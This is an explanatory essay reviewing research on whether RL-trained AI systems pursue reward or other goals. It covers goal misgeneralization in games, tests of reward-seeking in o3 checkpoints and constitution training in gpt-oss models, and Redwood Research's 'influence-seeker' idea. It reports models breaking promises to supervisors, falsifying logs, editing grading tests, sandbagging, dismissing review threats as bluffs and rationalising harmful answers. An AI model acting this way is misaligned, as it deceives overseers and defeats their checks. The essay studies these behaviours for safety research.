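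Finally, reward isn't the only thing that determines which systems people use. Developers test their systems before releasing them, and can retrain or discard those that behave badly. In one kind of test, developers make a system a real offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept it, even if it knew that the developers would then try to remove its motive. These tests work against reward-seekers, but they may favor systems that turn the offer down because they want to stay in use. Redwood Research calls such systems influence-seekers, and warns that developers who keep training until they see no more reward-seeking could end up with one. The principle gives us reason to expect this, because the direct design is now the one that seeks to pass the whole selection process, of which reward is only a part.

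Because many motives could produce good behavior in training and testing, researchers have to create cases in which the motives conflict. For example, OpenAI has taught a model that its grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite, to see whose preference the model follows.

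## What trained AI systems turn out to pursue

Researchers first built cases like this with agents that played simple video games. These agents saw only the screen and had no concept of a grader, so they could hardly have sought reward. The experiments tested whether an agent would learn to pursue the thing that earned it reward or something that merely correlated with that thing.

### The agent that ran past the coin

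Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

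Training gave the agent an external goal, but not the one its designers intended. Running to the end and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward, so training favored both equally, and running to the end was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to people, who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. The agent wasn't completely indifferent to coins, since it collected them somewhat more often than it would have if they were invisible.

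Training can separate two goals if they sometimes conflict. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent find it anywhere. But a slight conflict isn't always enough. In another of Langosco's games, a mouse learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area around the corner. A goal that earns slightly less reward than another can apparently survive training, and a slightly less reliable motive might survive natural selection in the same way.

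A third game suggests that a means can turn into an end, as with Stich's runner Tom. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it was worth collecting every one. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, so the extra keys were useless, but the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

### Goals left over from earlier training

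Agents can also keep pursuing a goal after the reward that produced it has stopped. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

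The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and for about 90% of new pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After the second round of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned to value the new feature less. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce quite different preferences.

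A language model can likewise contain several ways of behaving before reinforcement learning starts. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer as each of two characters about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero.

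The mathematics also shows what happens when two ways of behaving earn equal reward. In an idealized version of the experiment, each character has a score that determines how often the model uses it. During training, that score changes at the rate

*w*(*r* − *r̄*)

where *w* is how often the model uses the character, *r* is the character's average reward and *r̄* is the model's average reward. If two characters are equally good and better than the average, the one that starts out more common gains faster. Equal reward therefore doesn't mean that two motives are equally likely to end up in control. The experiment is artificial, but it supports the view that a model's habits before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal.

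### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Language models have a concept of graders, so they could learn to seek a grader's approval. This is harder to detect than an agent that has learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of the coin, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Training on more varied tasks might not fix this. Moving the coin penalizes an agent that runs to the wall, but a competent reward-seeker will work out what the grader rewards on the new tasks.

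In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as how much such beliefs affect what a model does. They didn't rely on stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognized this as a test. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

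Instead, the researchers trained each belief into the model with thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and textbooks. The documents described what the grader wanted but left out how AI systems behaved, because the model might simply have imitated that behavior.

One new belief isn't enough, because a model that learns that its grader likes double quotation marks might assume that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs about a disagreement:

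| | The grader prefers | The leadership prefers |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | double quotes | single quotes |
| The other copy | single quotes | double quotes |

They then subtracted the second copy's rate of using double quotes from the first copy's. The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed its grader and −100 for one that always followed the leadership. It would be zero for a model that used double quotes out of habit, because both copies would share the habit.

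To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. One likely reason is that the original model already leaned toward graders.

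### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All four came from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Responses changed much less across checkpoints when the disagreement didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

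The researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader affected honesty. A supervisor gave the model the access it needed only if it promised never to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model couldn't finish its task without that tool. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

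| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other. At the late checkpoint, they were almost 70 times as high. The researchers found a similar contrast in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

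The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty made the difference. The copy with this belief mostly kept its promise, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise less often than before, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty.

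Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests that graded it. On short programming tasks, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points for one feature of coding style. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

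These results are a problem for Turner's expectation that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce reward-seeking. They fit the prediction that training favors a motive aimed at whatever selection depends on. But they don't show that reward-seeking spread because it earned more reward. The best evidence for that comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training.

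If thinking about the grader helped o3, the benefit may not have come from exploiting the grader's mistakes. In an earlier study of the same training run, OpenAI found that explicit reasoning about graders and oversight increased, but observed very little successful cheating on the training tasks. Working out what a grader will reward may also help a model that completes its tasks honestly, for example when the instructions are vague. If so, more accurate grading would not remove all of the advantage of reward-seeking.

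The rise during o3's training also fits the simulations discussed earlier, in which reasoning about reward came to dominate once the training tasks were varied enough. But it doesn't test them. A test would require training similar models on narrower and wider ranges of tasks, and measuring how well reasoning about reward worked and how far it carried over between tasks.

### Does the system want approval for its own sake?

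Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing its goals. Their tests can show that a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants, but they can't show why, because both kinds of model would behave the same way.

The promise test also doesn't show that the late checkpoint met Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The checkpoint broke its promise to finish the task, and may have cared about both the task and the reward. A simpler test comes closer to showing that the checkpoint met the definition. In one version, a user asks for an odd number, but stray text indicates that a grader will reward an even one. The late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered "4."

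*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports results from many versions of this test. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, and more often than the released version of o3. It sometimes did so even when the instructions said that using the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of these cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. However, the wording of the instructions strongly affected the results, and a strange hint in a prompt may make a model think it is supposed to use the hint.

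In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that a schemer with long-term goals would have avoided such obvious misbehavior, so the model was probably close to wanting reward for its own sake. Another replied that the checkpoint had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to think it would lose anything by misbehaving. I find the reply persuasive, because a schemer hides its goals only if it expects to lose something by revealing them.

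The evidence of a rise is also limited because it comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was clear in some kinds of task but small or uncertain in others. Models didn't always recall what the documents had taught them, so a small gap could mean either that a model wasn't seeking reward or that it didn't recall the belief. The method also compares only a few authorities, and the model might have given more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

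The o3 that people used was not one of these checkpoints, and it had been through safety training. OpenAI compared it with the late checkpoint. In a test that strongly pushed the model to falsify logs, misbehavior fell from 95.2% in the checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. But in a test of whether the model would deliberately do badly to avoid unwanted consequences, misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

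The large improvement in the log test has two possible explanations. Safety training may have led the model to behave well for better reasons, or the model may still have been thinking about oversight without putting it into words. OpenAI could not yet tell which explanation was right.

### Can an intended goal survive opposing reward?

If training can instill a goal before reinforcement learning begins, that goal might keep a system from doing whatever earns reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They trained it to follow a "constitution" with five rules, which included avoiding serious harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. It also included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. They then rewarded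 the model for breaking some of the rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as math problems. Halfway through this training, models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on other prompts, the constitution-trained models' rate still reached 65%. The delay was about as long for a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so that rule wasn't the cause.

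Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon," so they hadn't simply forgotten the rules. The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. This doesn't show that any of these models wanted reward, because the training could have strengthened a habit of answering disguised requests, and the models with a constitution may have needed an excuse to act on it.

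Khursheed and colleagues also compared different reasons for following the rules. One constitution gave no reasons, another said that the model should follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and a third presented the other four rules as ways to serve American interests. All three constitutions gave way about equally, although we might expect a rule to last longer if the model treats it as an end and not a means. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, and nobody knows whether the models' motives had the structure that the constitutions described.

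The constitutions had more lasting effects on behavior that the new training didn't reward. Models with a constitution still learned to cheat on coding tasks when the researchers rewarded it, but they cheated on unrelated writing tasks only about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The preference for certain cheeses mostly persisted, while the preference for America often weakened.

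*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its medical advice became worse, but its behavior in other areas worsened much less than that of a model without the earlier training. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Training can therefore give a system goals other than reward, as Turner argued, and some effects of those goals can last through later training. But neither experiment shows an intended goal lasting long when training rewards the behavior it forbids. A parent's desire for a child's welfare doesn't usually face such pressure, because natural selection favors the care that the desire produces.
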